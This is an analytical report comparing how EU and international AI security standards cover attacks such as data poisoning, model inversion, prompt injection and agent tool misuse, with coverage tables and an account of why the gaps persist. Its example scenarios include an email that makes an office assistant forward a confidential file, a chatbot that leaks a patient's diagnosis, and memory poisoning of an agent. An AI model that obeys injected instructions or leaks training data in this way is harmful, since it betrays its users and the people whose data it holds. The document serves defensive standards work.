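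*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that any standard implementing the Act's cybersecurity requirement must cover the permissions of systems that call tools, and that software outside the model should enforce those permissions. This fits the test results on prompt injection, in which restricting permissions worked better than defences that relied on the model. Cline's agent was capable of open-ended code execution, which prEN 18282 lists as a risk, according to the paper.

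The evidence on the draft's treatment of agents is indirect. Luca Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts, which predate the May enquiry version. Confidentiality rules prevented them from citing individual clauses of prEN 18282, so they mostly inferred from the Act what a standard would need to contain. They link the draft to Article 15(4), whereas the enquiry version refers to Article 15(5). In the adopted Act, paragraph 4 covers errors and faults. The cybersecurity requirement was paragraph 4 only in the Commission's original proposal. Their argument about permissions clearly concerns cybersecurity, so the different number doesn't weaken it.

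They also found that recent research on attacks against agents, including OWASP's list of the ten main risks, had appeared too late for the January draft. The committee may have added some of it since, but none of the May version's headings mentions agents. Any such material would probably be on the single page about generative AI or among the examples in a non-binding annex.

Their strongest conclusion, which goes beyond security, is that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways the provider can't trace. An attacker could cause such a change by poisoning the agent's stored memory, and a test before release wouldn't reveal it. The draft has a subclause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, which might require new tests when a system changes, but the provider would first have to notice the change.

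### The Cyber Resilience Act standards

Some products outside the high-risk category will still have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to hardware and software products with digital elements. Its main requirements take effect in December 2027, the same month as the first high-risk duties under the AI Act. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

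An ETSI group is writing 17 standards under the Cyber Resilience Act for particular kinds of product, such as password managers, connected toys and smart home assistants. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) reports that the drafts went to 41 member organisations in the summer, with comment periods ending between mid-September and mid-November. Sandra Feliciano, who chairs the group, co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*, so the paper's account of these standards comes partly from someone responsible for them.

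Sorting standards by product makes some tests easier to define, since a password manager has a much narrower job than "a high-risk AI system". But the rules for an AI attack may then depend on the product that contains the model. For example, a smart home assistant that reads messages aloud could follow instructions hidden in one. The assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its maker would look to the Cyber Resilience Act standard for that product before prEN 18282.

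Some products will fall under both laws. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only if the maker's declaration of conformity shows that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. For example, if the recruitment company sold its CV-screening system as installed software, it would have to show that the model adequately resists attempts to recover applicants' records, even if it had secured the updates, passwords and network connections.

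## What a threat-by-threat map of the standards shows

Nobody appears to have published a table showing which standard deals with which attack, though companies defending AI systems would find one useful. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported that no mapping existed between prEN 18282, EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, and none seems to have been published by early December. The paper argues that every provider therefore has to work out the overlaps alone, and that the authorities that supervise the market will eventually have to settle the conflicting interpretations.

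Several groups have mapped parts of the field, but their results are hard to combine because they compared different documents and counted different things.

### What earlier mappings counted

In a May 2025 technical report, TR 104 065, ETSI went through the AI Act article by article and listed which of its own documents might help a company with each one. Another table links the 13 principles of TS 104 223, the specification that became EN 304 223, to articles of the Act. Seven of the principles are linked to Article 15, which contains the cybersecurity requirement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* seems to have overlooked this table, because it also says that nobody had mapped the three standards to the Act.

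A mapping by article doesn't show whether a principle covers a particular attack. Principle 3 contains the only provision in EN 304 223 that names model inversion, and ETSI links that principle mainly to Article 9, on risk management. A company that looked only under Article 15 would miss it. In its entry for Article 15, ETSI wrote that metrics for cybersecurity were "gaining interest" among standards bodies, which suggests ETSI had few to offer. ETSI calls the mapping indicative and warns that following a linked document doesn't guarantee conformity with the article.

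ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports further mappings of EN 304 223 to NIST's AI Cyber Profile and to Singapore's guidelines on AI security. It mentions no mapping to ISO/IEC 27090 or prEN 18282, although it lists experts from the committees behind both as contributors to EN 304 223.

In the GuardAI project's review, Mavroyiannos and colleagues kept 152 published standards after screening titles, but only 28 after reading the official scopes. More than four-fifths of the standards with promising titles therefore did not suit the project. Title screening can also miss relevant standards, and this error is harder to detect. A standard with an unpromising title may contain a useful clause on data poisoning but be rejected before anyone reads its scope. The review doesn't show which attacks the documents cover.

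The harmonisation status column in its table could mislead readers about the law. In February 2026, the table listed the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality as harmonised, eight months before the Commission's first citation of an AI Act standard took effect. The team probably meant that Europe had adopted the international text, but adoption alone does not have the legal effect of harmonisation.

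*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined fewer documents much more closely. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written, and four industry experts checked the findings. The researchers found 136 concerns, each rated from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for severity. By the team's count, NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO's toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

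These percentages don't apply to ISO or ETSI standards, because the audit included none. The team also acknowledges that the ICO's toolkit and ALTAI were not meant as security guides, though some organisations use them that way. The method is also weak at finding gaps, because each concern had to refer to a specific phrase or provision. A document with several clumsy sentences about data storage could therefore score worse than one that never mentions model inversion.

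In November 2026 Zhou and colleagues rated seven groups of frameworks and regulations against six security goals for AI models that companies sell as online services. They rated a goal "covered" if a framework listed concrete threats or requirements for it, and "partly covered" if the framework addressed it only through general governance or a neighbouring category. The only ISO standard they rated was ISO/IEC 42001, which they found addresses most of the goals only at the management-system level. The comparison omits EN 304 223, which had been available for almost a year, and ISO/IEC 27090, which had been available for a few weeks.

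The UK government commissioned reviews from Queen's University Belfast and the security company Mindgard in 2024, but they came too early to assess any of the three AI security standards. ENISA's 2023 study was also too early.

The most relevant criticism on generative AI concerns agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a survey that divides threats to agents into five categories, and says the standards for the AI Act might not substantively address two of them. It also says that none of the product-specific standards under the Cyber Resilience Act covers AI products, and that the general standards deal with conventional failures rather than data poisoning or prompt injection. Its assessment of the AI Act standards is based on drafts that predate the May version of prEN 18282.

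None of these mappings rates ISO/IEC 27090 or the current prEN 18282 attack by attack, so anyone who cites the mappings to show that standards neglect model inversion or generative AI is relying mostly on evidence about other documents.

### The coverage map

The table below applies the six coverage levels to the twelve attacks.

The "general" column covers ISO/IEC 27001, the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness. It leaves out the guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, which is not free to read.

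"Not public" means that a reader has to buy the text and that no public description establishes the level. For prEN 18282, the free parts of the draft establish a minimum level, which the table marks with a plus sign.

| Attack | General ISO/IEC standards | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Absent | Recommended | Required | Described+ |
| Model poisoning | Absent | Recommended | Required | Named+ |
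| Evasion | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Described+ |
| Model inversion | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Named+ |
| Membership inference | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Named+ |
| Training data extraction | Absent | Not public | Recommended | Named+ |
| Model extraction | Absent | Recommended | Required | Described+ |
| Direct prompt injection | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Described+ |
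| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Recommended | Named | Described+ |
| System prompt disclosure | Absent | Not public | Absent | Named+ |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Absent | Not public | Absent | Not public |
| Supply chain tampering | Absent | Not public | Required | Not public |

The reasons for the ratings of model inversion and indirect prompt injection are as follows.

| Standard | Model inversion | Indirect prompt injection |
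|---|---|---|
| General ISO/IEC standards | Absent: ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to identify risks, but its requirements don't name this one. | Absent: the ISO/IEC 24029 series checks whether outputs stay stable, which doesn't reveal whether a model obeyed text in a document. |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Recommended: IsecT reports about a page of advice per threat, including how to detect and mitigate it. | Recommended: IsecT reports the same for prompt injection, without saying whether the standard separates the indirect kind. |
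| EN 304 223 | Recommended: threat modelling "should" address it. | Named: the term appears only in the introduction. |
| prEN 18282 | Named+: a note lists it as a confidentiality attack, but the clauses on measures and testing are not public. | Described+: the draft defines it, but the page on generative AI is not public. |

Some of the other ratings could have gone either way. EN 304 223 never uses the word "evasion", but its definition of an adversarial attack means nearly the same thing, and it requires systems to withstand such attacks. Prompt injection also fits that definition, so a reader who counted every attack that fits would raise both prompt injection rows to "required".

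The map doesn't do this, because a developer who had never heard of prompt injection wouldn't learn about it from that provision. Someone who cares more about what an auditor could enforce than what a developer would learn might reasonably choose the other rating.

Model poisoning counts as "required" only because ETSI gives it as an example of an attack that developers must mitigate if they offer customers an API. That requirement doesn't cover an employee who alters the parameters. Model extraction has a firmer basis because developers must also protect model parameters that could be confidential.

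### Where coverage is thin, and where it overlaps

No cell in the map reaches "testable". ISO/IEC 27090 cannot because it contains no requirements, and EN 304 223 sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Of the standards in the map, only prEN 18282 could still contain such a test, in its unpublished clauses.

The provision in EN 304 223 that comes closest concerns supply chain tampering. It requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Someone who downloads a model can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one, which gives a clear yes or no on whether the file has changed. But the provision doesn't require anyone to make this comparison, and a matching hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the developer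 calculated it.

ETSI's 2024 technical report *Security Testing of AI* deals with this kind of question more generally. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, it covers ways to decide whether a test has found a vulnerability and criteria for when to stop testing. A testable provision needs both, though the report isn't binding.

In the EN 304 223 column, attacks that corrupt or copy a model are marked "required". The three attacks that reveal training data are marked "recommended", and the four that work through prompts or tools are marked "named" or "absent". A company that did only what the standard requires would therefore have much less reason to consider attacks that expose the patients or employees in its training data than to consider model theft or sabotage.

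All three AI security standards mention model inversion, but no provision that is free to read specifies what a company must do about it.

System prompt disclosure and the misuse of an agent's tools have the least coverage. Neither reaches "recommended" in any publicly available text. Less formal guidance has addressed these threats faster. Zhou and colleagues note that OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, a list of the main risks to applications built on language models, has entries for leaked system prompts and for "excessive agency", where a system can do too much.

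The row on tools is also the most misleading in the table. The cell for EN 304 223 is marked "absent" because the standard doesn't mention attackers who hijack an agent. But the standard does require restricting an AI system's permissions, which would protect a developer better than general advice would.

Training data extraction may be less neglected than its "not public" cell under ISO/IEC 27090 suggests, because a draft of the companion privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27091, covered it.

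The nearly empty first column is unsurprising because the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 govern an organisation's processes, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with the AI Act and NIST's framework. An annex lists sources of risk specific to AI, but the paper's examples are model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs) and lack of explainability, neither of which is an attack.

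The three AI security standards overlap most on data poisoning, evasion and model extraction, which all of them cover in some detail. Overlap can be useful if the documents add to each other. For data poisoning, a company might take advice on detection from ISO/IEC 27090 and keep the records of public data sources that EN 304 223 requires. But it can't tell from any published document whether those records would also satisfy the measures in prEN 18282, so it may do similar work twice.

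Different names can also hide an overlap. Zhou and colleagues point out that Article 15 of the AI Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components. The draft prEN 18282 takes its list of attacks from that Article, so it may cover a corrupted pre-trained model under model poisoning, while EN 304 223 treats it as a supply chain problem. Equivalent requirements in the two standards could therefore appear in different rows.

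### One leaked letter under several definitions

Inconsistent terminology causes the most trouble for model inversion. Suppose a clinic trains a chatbot on letters to its patients. Someone types the opening of a standard letter, and the chatbot completes it with a real patient's name and diagnosis, word for word. The documents would classify this single attack in different ways.

| Document | Meaning of "model inversion" | How the letter would count |
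|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | A form of data reconstruction, which produces examples similar to the training data | As training data extraction |
| EN 304 223 | Inferring sensitive information about the training data by analysing the model's outputs | As model inversion |
| prEN 18282 | No separate definition; a note lists it among confidentiality attacks, which extract, infer or reconstruct sensitive information | As a confidentiality attack, of no particular kind |
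| ISO/IEC 27090 | Definition not public; IsecT pairs it with membership inference, as ways to distinguish the data points used in training | Unclear |

If the chatbot reproduced a page from a published novel instead of the letter, the attack would be the same under NIST's definition, because the chatbot would still be reproducing its training data. Under EN 304 223 it probably wouldn't be model inversion, because text that anyone can buy isn't sensitive information. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues recovered would therefore count as a successful attack under NIST's definition, but probably not under EN 304 223.

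These differences would distort any measure of how common the attack is. If a regulator logged 45 cases of chatbots repeating private text and five of reconstructed faces, it would count five cases of model inversion under NIST's definition and 50 under ETSI's. Someone could read the larger figure as proof that the standards had failed to stop an attack on face recognition systems, when most of the cases involved chatbots repeating text.

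Test reports have the same problem. A supplier might truthfully state that it had tested a chatbot for model inversion under EN 304 223 after checking only whether the chatbot repeated training text. A customer who knew the term's research meaning might assume that the supplier had tried to reconstruct people's features from the model. Describing the procedure would avoid the confusion: "We gave the model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training letters and checked whether it produced the next 50."

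Summaries can change a definition further. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, an online guide to the standard, describes model inversion as the "extraction of sensitive training data from model outputs". ETSI's own wording is broader. Someone who works out that a neighbour's record was in an HIV clinic's training data (membership inference) has inferred something sensitive without extracting any of the record, which fits ETSI's definition but not the summary's. A company that relied on the summary could leave membership inference out of its tests.

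### Why counting mentions misleads

Counting how often a standard names an attack doesn't show whether its provisions cover that attack. The arc42 guide lists six threats that EN 304 223 "explicitly addresses", including membership inference and indirect prompt injection. Each of these two terms appears exactly once in the standard, so a count would treat them as equal. But membership inference is in a numbered provision, so a developer who follows the recommendation will consider it, while indirect prompt injection is in the introduction, which doesn't require anyone to act on it.

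A search can also miss the most useful text. Provision 5.2.5-4 of EN 304 223, on reverse engineering the training data, comes closest to a test for model inversion but doesn't contain the word "inversion". A search for "inference" finds mostly irrelevant text, because four of the five uses have the word's ordinary meaning of reaching a conclusion or making a prediction.

Counting provisions isn't much better. ETSI described TS 104 223 as having 72 "trackable principles", which encourages companies to keep a 72-row checklist. Provision 5.1.3-1 names model inversion only in a recommendation, so a developer could honestly tick its row without having thought about the attack.

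EN 304 223 mentions nine of the twelve attacks on the map (75%), requires action on five (42%) and sets a test for none. A supplier or a critic could accurately describe the standard's coverage with whichever of these figures suits their case.

Zhou and colleagues' ratings show how a scoring rule can affect a ranking. They rate OWASP's *Top 10* as covering the integrity of a model's behaviour because it lists prompt injection and related threats. They rate the AI Act as only partly covering it because Article 15 applies just to high-risk systems and Article 55 just to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This rule makes sense for judging whether a document addresses the threats to online AI services in general. Ranking the documents by how much they oblige someone to do would reverse the order, because OWASP's list is voluntary and providers of high-risk systems will have to obey Article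 15.

### How far to trust a map

Any map of this kind depends on access to the standards' texts, which many mapmakers don't have. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes a crosswalk, a table that matches equivalent parts of seventeen frameworks. Reviewers found and corrected wrong ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in seven of its rows. They couldn't check the ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers because that standard is behind a paywall and they had only secondary summaries. They also left the substance of the mapping unchanged. Readers couldn't spot such errors without buying the standards.

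The ISO/IEC 27090 column above has a similar weakness because it relies on IsecT's partial description. Someone who buys the standard might find that it covers supply chain tampering in detail, or that the model inversion cell should read "described".

Even when the full texts are available, provisions that use the same words can impose different duties. ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 9 of the AI Act both require an organisation to manage risk, so a crosswalk would naturally pair them, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that they mean different things by "risk". ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the organisation's own objectives. Article 9 covers risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore meet the ISO requirement in full while doing little of what Article 9 requires.

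The map also depends on judgement, as the close calls on prompt injection show. When two members of Zhou's team independently classified the same 30 research papers, their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest on whether researchers had tested a defence against attackers who adapt to it. Deciding whether a provision in a standard "mentions" an attack is a similar task, so two careful readers would probably disagree about a few of the 48 cells.

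The table above omits the main gap Zhou and colleagues found because a map like this only shows gaps related to the attacks it lists, and none of the twelve corresponds to it. The gap is that no framework they examined requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a query or how many tokens the provider should have charged for. A reseller could swap an expensive model for a cheap one, and the customer would have few ways to find out. This matters for security as well as money, because a company that had tested the expensive model for prompt injection would be relying on results for a model it wasn't using.

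Maps of standards go out of date quickly. ETSI's comparison with the AI Act was seven months old when EN 304 223 replaced the specification that the comparison assessed. The prEN 18282 column could change as soon as January 12, 2027, the planned publication date. If the final text contains acceptance criteria for confidentiality attacks, the model inversion cell could move from "named" to "testable".

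## Why the gaps persist, and whether standards should fill them

No standard on the map is known to contain a pass/fail test for model inversion or prompt injection. The usual explanation is that attacks change every few months while committees take years to write a standard. This partly explains the thin coverage of AI agents, but not the gap on model inversion, which researchers described in 2014, eight years before work on ISO/IEC 27090 began. The evidence is uneven for the other proposed causes, which are unsettled science, drafting rules, committee membership and the way committees divide their work.

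### Drafting time

IsecT estimates that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare, and ISO/IEC 27090 took about four. The table lists work on that standard and on prEN 18282 alongside changes in attacks. Some of the attack dates come from research that Zhou and colleagues cite.

| Period | Standards | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Work on ISO/IEC 27090 begins | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
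| 2023 | Drafting continues | Researchers demonstrate indirect prompt injection on real applications |
| 2024 | National bodies vote on a committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 | Researchers steal part of a commercial language model through its API |
| 2025 | National bodies vote on the next draft of ISO/IEC 27090; prEN 18282 misses its August date for public enquiry | The flaw EchoLeak shows that an email can make an office assistant leak data |
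| January to May 2026 | The final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 appears; the enquiry on prEN 18282 opens | OWASP's list of the main risks for agents is available, too late for the January draft of prEN 18282 |
| October and November 2026 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST issues a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents |

When the ISO/IEC 27090 project started, few people had used a chatbot built on a large language model, let alone one that could send emails. The published text still covers prompt injection, so a long project can add a new attack while it is under way. But the standard probably won't cover anything researchers discovered after the final draft appeared in March 2026 until the next edition.

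Reviewing a draft standard may take longer than writing it. In February 2025, van der Veer told OWASP's board that a working group had approved the security standard for the AI Act, and that the Commission and EU countries had begun a consultation on it on February 7 (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025). The public enquiry opened 15 months later. The Commission's deadline for the AI Act standards had been August 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. ETUC (2025) reported that JTC 21 had drawn up a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, which suggests that the committee saw comments as a bottleneck. The February text may also have needed a lot of work.

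Slow drafting is probably not the main reason for the gaps, since the fastest-drafted standard does not have the most current coverage. EN 304 223 went from a British code to an adopted standard in ten months, yet it mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. ISO/IEC 27090 took about five times as long and devotes roughly a page to prompt injection. Drafting time better explains why the standards omit agents than why they lack tests.

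### Unsettled science

A committee can't easily set a limit on leakage while researchers disagree about how to measure it. A standard for prompt injection is hard to set because much of the published evidence comes from weak tests. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against attacks on a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five had been fully evaluated against attackers who adapt to the defence, seven partially and eight not at all. Only 15 of the 50 defences in their whole review had been tested on a commercial service. A committee choosing a pass mark would therefore know how most defences perform against a fixed list of attacks, but not against a determined attacker.

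This is the best explanation for why standards set no threshold for model inversion, but it is a weaker explanation for why they don't require any measurement. Researchers have had a widely used metric for membership inference since 2022, and a standard could require developers to report the result without setting an acceptable level. The results would mean little unless the standard also specified the test procedure, because a developer who tested with a weak attack would understate the risk. But committees know how to specify procedures, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 already has organisations choose a threshold for robustness before they test.

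The state of the science also doesn't explain why standards lack tests of an agent's permissions. Checking whether an email assistant can delete a message is ordinary engineering, and a tester can do it by having the assistant try.

### Wording meant to last

Legislators and standards committees often avoid naming particular technologies so that they don't have to revise a text whenever the technology changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a deliberate choice of this kind. The definition covers agents without naming them, so an agent falls under the rules from its first day on the market, but its developer gets little help in working out what to look for.

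Neutral wording can still be precise. Under the ISO and IEC drafting directives, committees should include only objectively verifiable requirements and specify performance rather than design where possible. A limit on how many recognisable likenesses an attacker may obtain doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would apply equally to a face recognition system built in 2015 and one built next year. The preference for neutral wording may help explain why EN 304 223 never mentions direct prompt injection, but it can't explain why the standard sets no figure for the duty to "withstand" attacks.

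A different drafting rule may matter more. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating trade barriers. So ISO/IEC 27090 could not specify an amount of leakage that satisfies Article 15, even if its drafters agreed on one. Article 15 sets no minimum level of resilience either, because the law leaves the details to standards. The international standard leaves them to the company, and the European draft may do the same.

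### Who sits on the committees

Critics of the European process suspect that companies prefer vague rules and have enough seats to get them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members of JTC 21. Of the 143 it identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its researcher Bram Vranken accuses large technology companies of favouring "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules".

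The count is incomplete. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, so the campaigners identified fewer than half, and the others may have different employers. The campaigners complained to the European Commission that there was no public list of participants. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle for standards organisations and said that CEN-CENELEC reminds participants of its code of conduct at the start of every meeting, but it did not identify the participants. The group later took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, as the Commission's submission to that inquiry records.

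Cost keeps some people out of standards development. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* describes the process as lengthy and highly technical, and relays a concern that citizens and small firms will have too little say. Standards bodies also charge for documents because they need the income. A small German company would have paid at least €383.40 to read both the draft of prEN 18282 and the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090. Staff time for several years of meetings would cost far more.

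None of this proves that companies kept tests out of the standards. Proving it would require an earlier draft that contained a test and a record of who objected to it, and confidentiality rules make such evidence hard to get. Companies also have different interests, since a firm that sells security testing gains from strict requirements, while a firm that has to pass the tests may not.

The standards committees may also lack expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that most members of SC 42 lack the deep technical knowledge of AI that staff at government AI safety institutes have, and that industry could capture the committee as a result. It recommends making the institutes SC 42's main advisers on AI. The criticism applies more directly to the management and robustness standards than to ISO/IEC 27090, which SC 27 wrote.

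More open processes haven't produced sharper requirements so far. The British code behind EN 304 223 went through a public consultation, but the standard still sets no numerical threshold. NIST says that more than 6,500 people joined the community that contributed to its profile on AI and cybersecurity. Most of them probably never proposed any text, but joining didn't require a seat on a national committee. Wider participation would make the European process fairer and easier to check, but it is much less certain that it would also produce tests.

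### Threats that cross boundaries

Suppose a stranger's email makes an AI office assistant forward a confidential personnel file. Ordinary security standards cover the mail filter that the email passed through. The model following the email's instructions is a matter for AI security, the assistant's permission to forward files is a matter for access management, and the disclosure of an employee's record is a matter for privacy. Each committee can reasonably treat most of the incident as another committee's subject, which probably helps explain why misuse of an agent's tools has so little coverage.

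The problem is also split across several laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* covers eight areas of EU legislation besides the AI Act, including data protection, product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards from different committees may also conflict. ISO and IEC usually set up separate committees for general technologies such as AI and for sectors such as medical devices, and these committees often work at different times, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. A hospital that combines their standards in one management system has no guarantee that the concepts match.

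Standards bodies have recognised the problem. In April 2026, several initiatives met in Washington and founded a forum called MOSAIC to coordinate their work on AI security. Its first aims, according to MOSAIC's *News & announcements*, include simplifying terminology, better aligning existing guidance and mapping the participating initiatives. The map would show companies which groups exist, but not necessarily which attacks each one covers.

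Two international documents, ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft of ISO/IEC 27091, cover model inversion, so boundaries between standards don't explain why there is no test for it. Neither document can set a requirement, because both are guidance.

### Specific tests or stable principles

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues argue for specific requirements. If a standard requires developers to "adequately protect" a model's parameters, each team will decide for itself what is adequate, even within one company. Gekker and colleagues want the standard to name the controls and specify properties that an auditor can measure, so that companies can't comply without becoming more secure. For monitoring, these properties include how quickly a system detects an attack, how often it raises a false alarm and how much of the activity it covers.

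A standard would need more than one of these figures. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and one contains an attack. A detector that flags every email catches the attack but is useless. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails raises about 100 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Both detectors would satisfy a requirement to "monitor for prompt injection".

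The main objection is that a precise test can quickly become a bad one. If a standard had capped successful model inversion at 20% and prescribed the attack that researchers normally used, two of the four defences in the earlier table of Smith and colleagues' results would have passed. Products that used them could have stayed certified for years while an attacker with an adapted method recovered about half the faces or more. Developers would also have had a reason to tune their defences to the prescribed attack.

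Gekker and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by calling for regular review and for rules on handling threats that a standard doesn't yet cover. They also class defining adequate protection as a research challenge, so they aren't claiming that a committee could set the numbers today. The experts they consulted ranked AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important priorities. Some of the authors would profit from stricter testing, but RAND, a research organisation that employs several of them, used reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. The authors' financial interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but vague requirements are still hard to audit.

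People who favour general standards argue that AI changes too fast for detailed ones. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages security engineering and risk management at NIST, says that NIST's standards can't keep up with technologies like AI (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). IsecT argues that the best standards become stable platforms that ISO improves with each edition and markets come to rely on. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. On this view, a standard should set duties that will still make sense in ten years, such as limiting what an agent can do and testing a model before release, and leave the details to documents that can be revised within weeks.

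That arrangement works only if companies have to follow the faster document. At present they don't, because EN 304 223's guide is optional and prEN 18282 makes no other document compulsory. But if a harmonised standard required companies to follow the latest version of a website, the site's editors could change the requirements for a legal presumption under EU law without review by the Commission.

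Smart card certification is a partial precedent for AI. The Common Criteria stay fairly stable, while laboratories, chip makers and certification authorities maintain separate guidance on current attacks. Evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, and the card must resist attacks up to a set level of difficulty. AI would be somewhat harder to certify this way, because a chip's design stays fixed after certification, whereas a chatbot's provider may change the model several times a year.

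Both sides accept that some details must change often, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Which details belong in the main standard depends on the attack. Permission tests could go into a main standard now. For model inversion, the main standard could require developers to attack their own models with at least a specified amount of effort and disclose the results. A companion document, revised every year, could list the attacks to use. Limits on leakage would probably have to come from sector regulators, who know what kind of data is involved, such as celebrity photographs or HIV records.

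### OWASP's route into the standards

The OWASP AI Exchange is already a document that can be updated faster than a standard. The project now describes it as 383 pages of free, constantly evolving guidance. A committee that copies from it can start with material practitioners have already discussed. Besides its official partnerships, the project shares people with the committees. OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* lists Van der Veer as a member of the working group for ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 and as a co-editor and expert in the JTC 21 group that works on cybersecurity for the AI Act.

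This route gives volunteers an influence that most small organisations lack. In the message to OWASP's board, Van der Veer proposed publicising the work as proof that practitioners keep standards practical and fair. The route also concentrates influence, so if the Exchange describes an attack badly, the same mistake could appear in both the international and European standards, and a reader might mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

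The Exchange can add a new attack at any time, but the text copied into ISO/IEC 27090 stays the same until ISO revises the standard. The Exchange also has no legal force and sets no general limit on leakage, so developers can learn from it which defences to consider but still have to decide how much protection is enough.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is trying to be more specific by writing guidance for particular uses of AI. Its catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, has many blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular situation. NIST thought separate overlays for different types of AI system would be more useful than a single one for all AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five uses: adapting a generative model,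 using predictive AI, running one agent, running several agents and developing AI. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST (2026) describes its method in the January 2026 outline of the first overlay. NIST matches each attack in its taxonomy to controls that would hinder it, notes which of these an organisation with a normal security programme should already have, and then adapts the controls to each use. The overlay can still include a control the organisation already has. For example, the sample entry on least privilege gives guidance on applying that control to predictive AI. Every entry is meant to carry the code of the relevant attack, so a reader could look up model inversion and find the matching controls. One of the two example uses is software that screens job applicants' CVs,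 and the proposed controls include differential privacy, output filtering and penetration testing.

The blanks could hold the numbers that other standards lack. For example, an overlay could recommend a maximum ε for differential privacy in a recruitment system. The outline doesn't go that far. Its summary table marks only one of 11 sample controls, on vulnerability scanning, for a recommended value, and the other ten would get only explanatory text. NIST also tells organisations that they may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

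The overlays have been slow too. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and first aimed for a draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In the January outline, NIST moved the target to between April and June 2026, and in May Pillitteri expected the predictive AI draft that summer. On October 20 the project's page still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, which would be faster than ISO/IEC 27090, but not by much more than a year or two.

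NIST updates its attack taxonomy more quickly. It replaced the January 2024 edition after 14 months and released the next draft, with a separate index of attacks on agents, on November 9, 2026 (NIST, 2026). Comments close on December 18. The overlays rely on the March 2025 edition, so NIST may have to update the codes before it finishes the first volume.

### China's generative AI standard

China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Zhou and colleagues report that these include security requirements for training data and the model, which go beyond the content and privacy rules in the country's 2023 regulation. "GB/T" means the national standard is recommended, so it isn't binding by itself.

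The standard grew out of a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. The document required reviewers to check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Both requirements are testable, even though the model writes free text, which weakens the argument that generative AI is too open-ended for a standard to set numerical thresholds.

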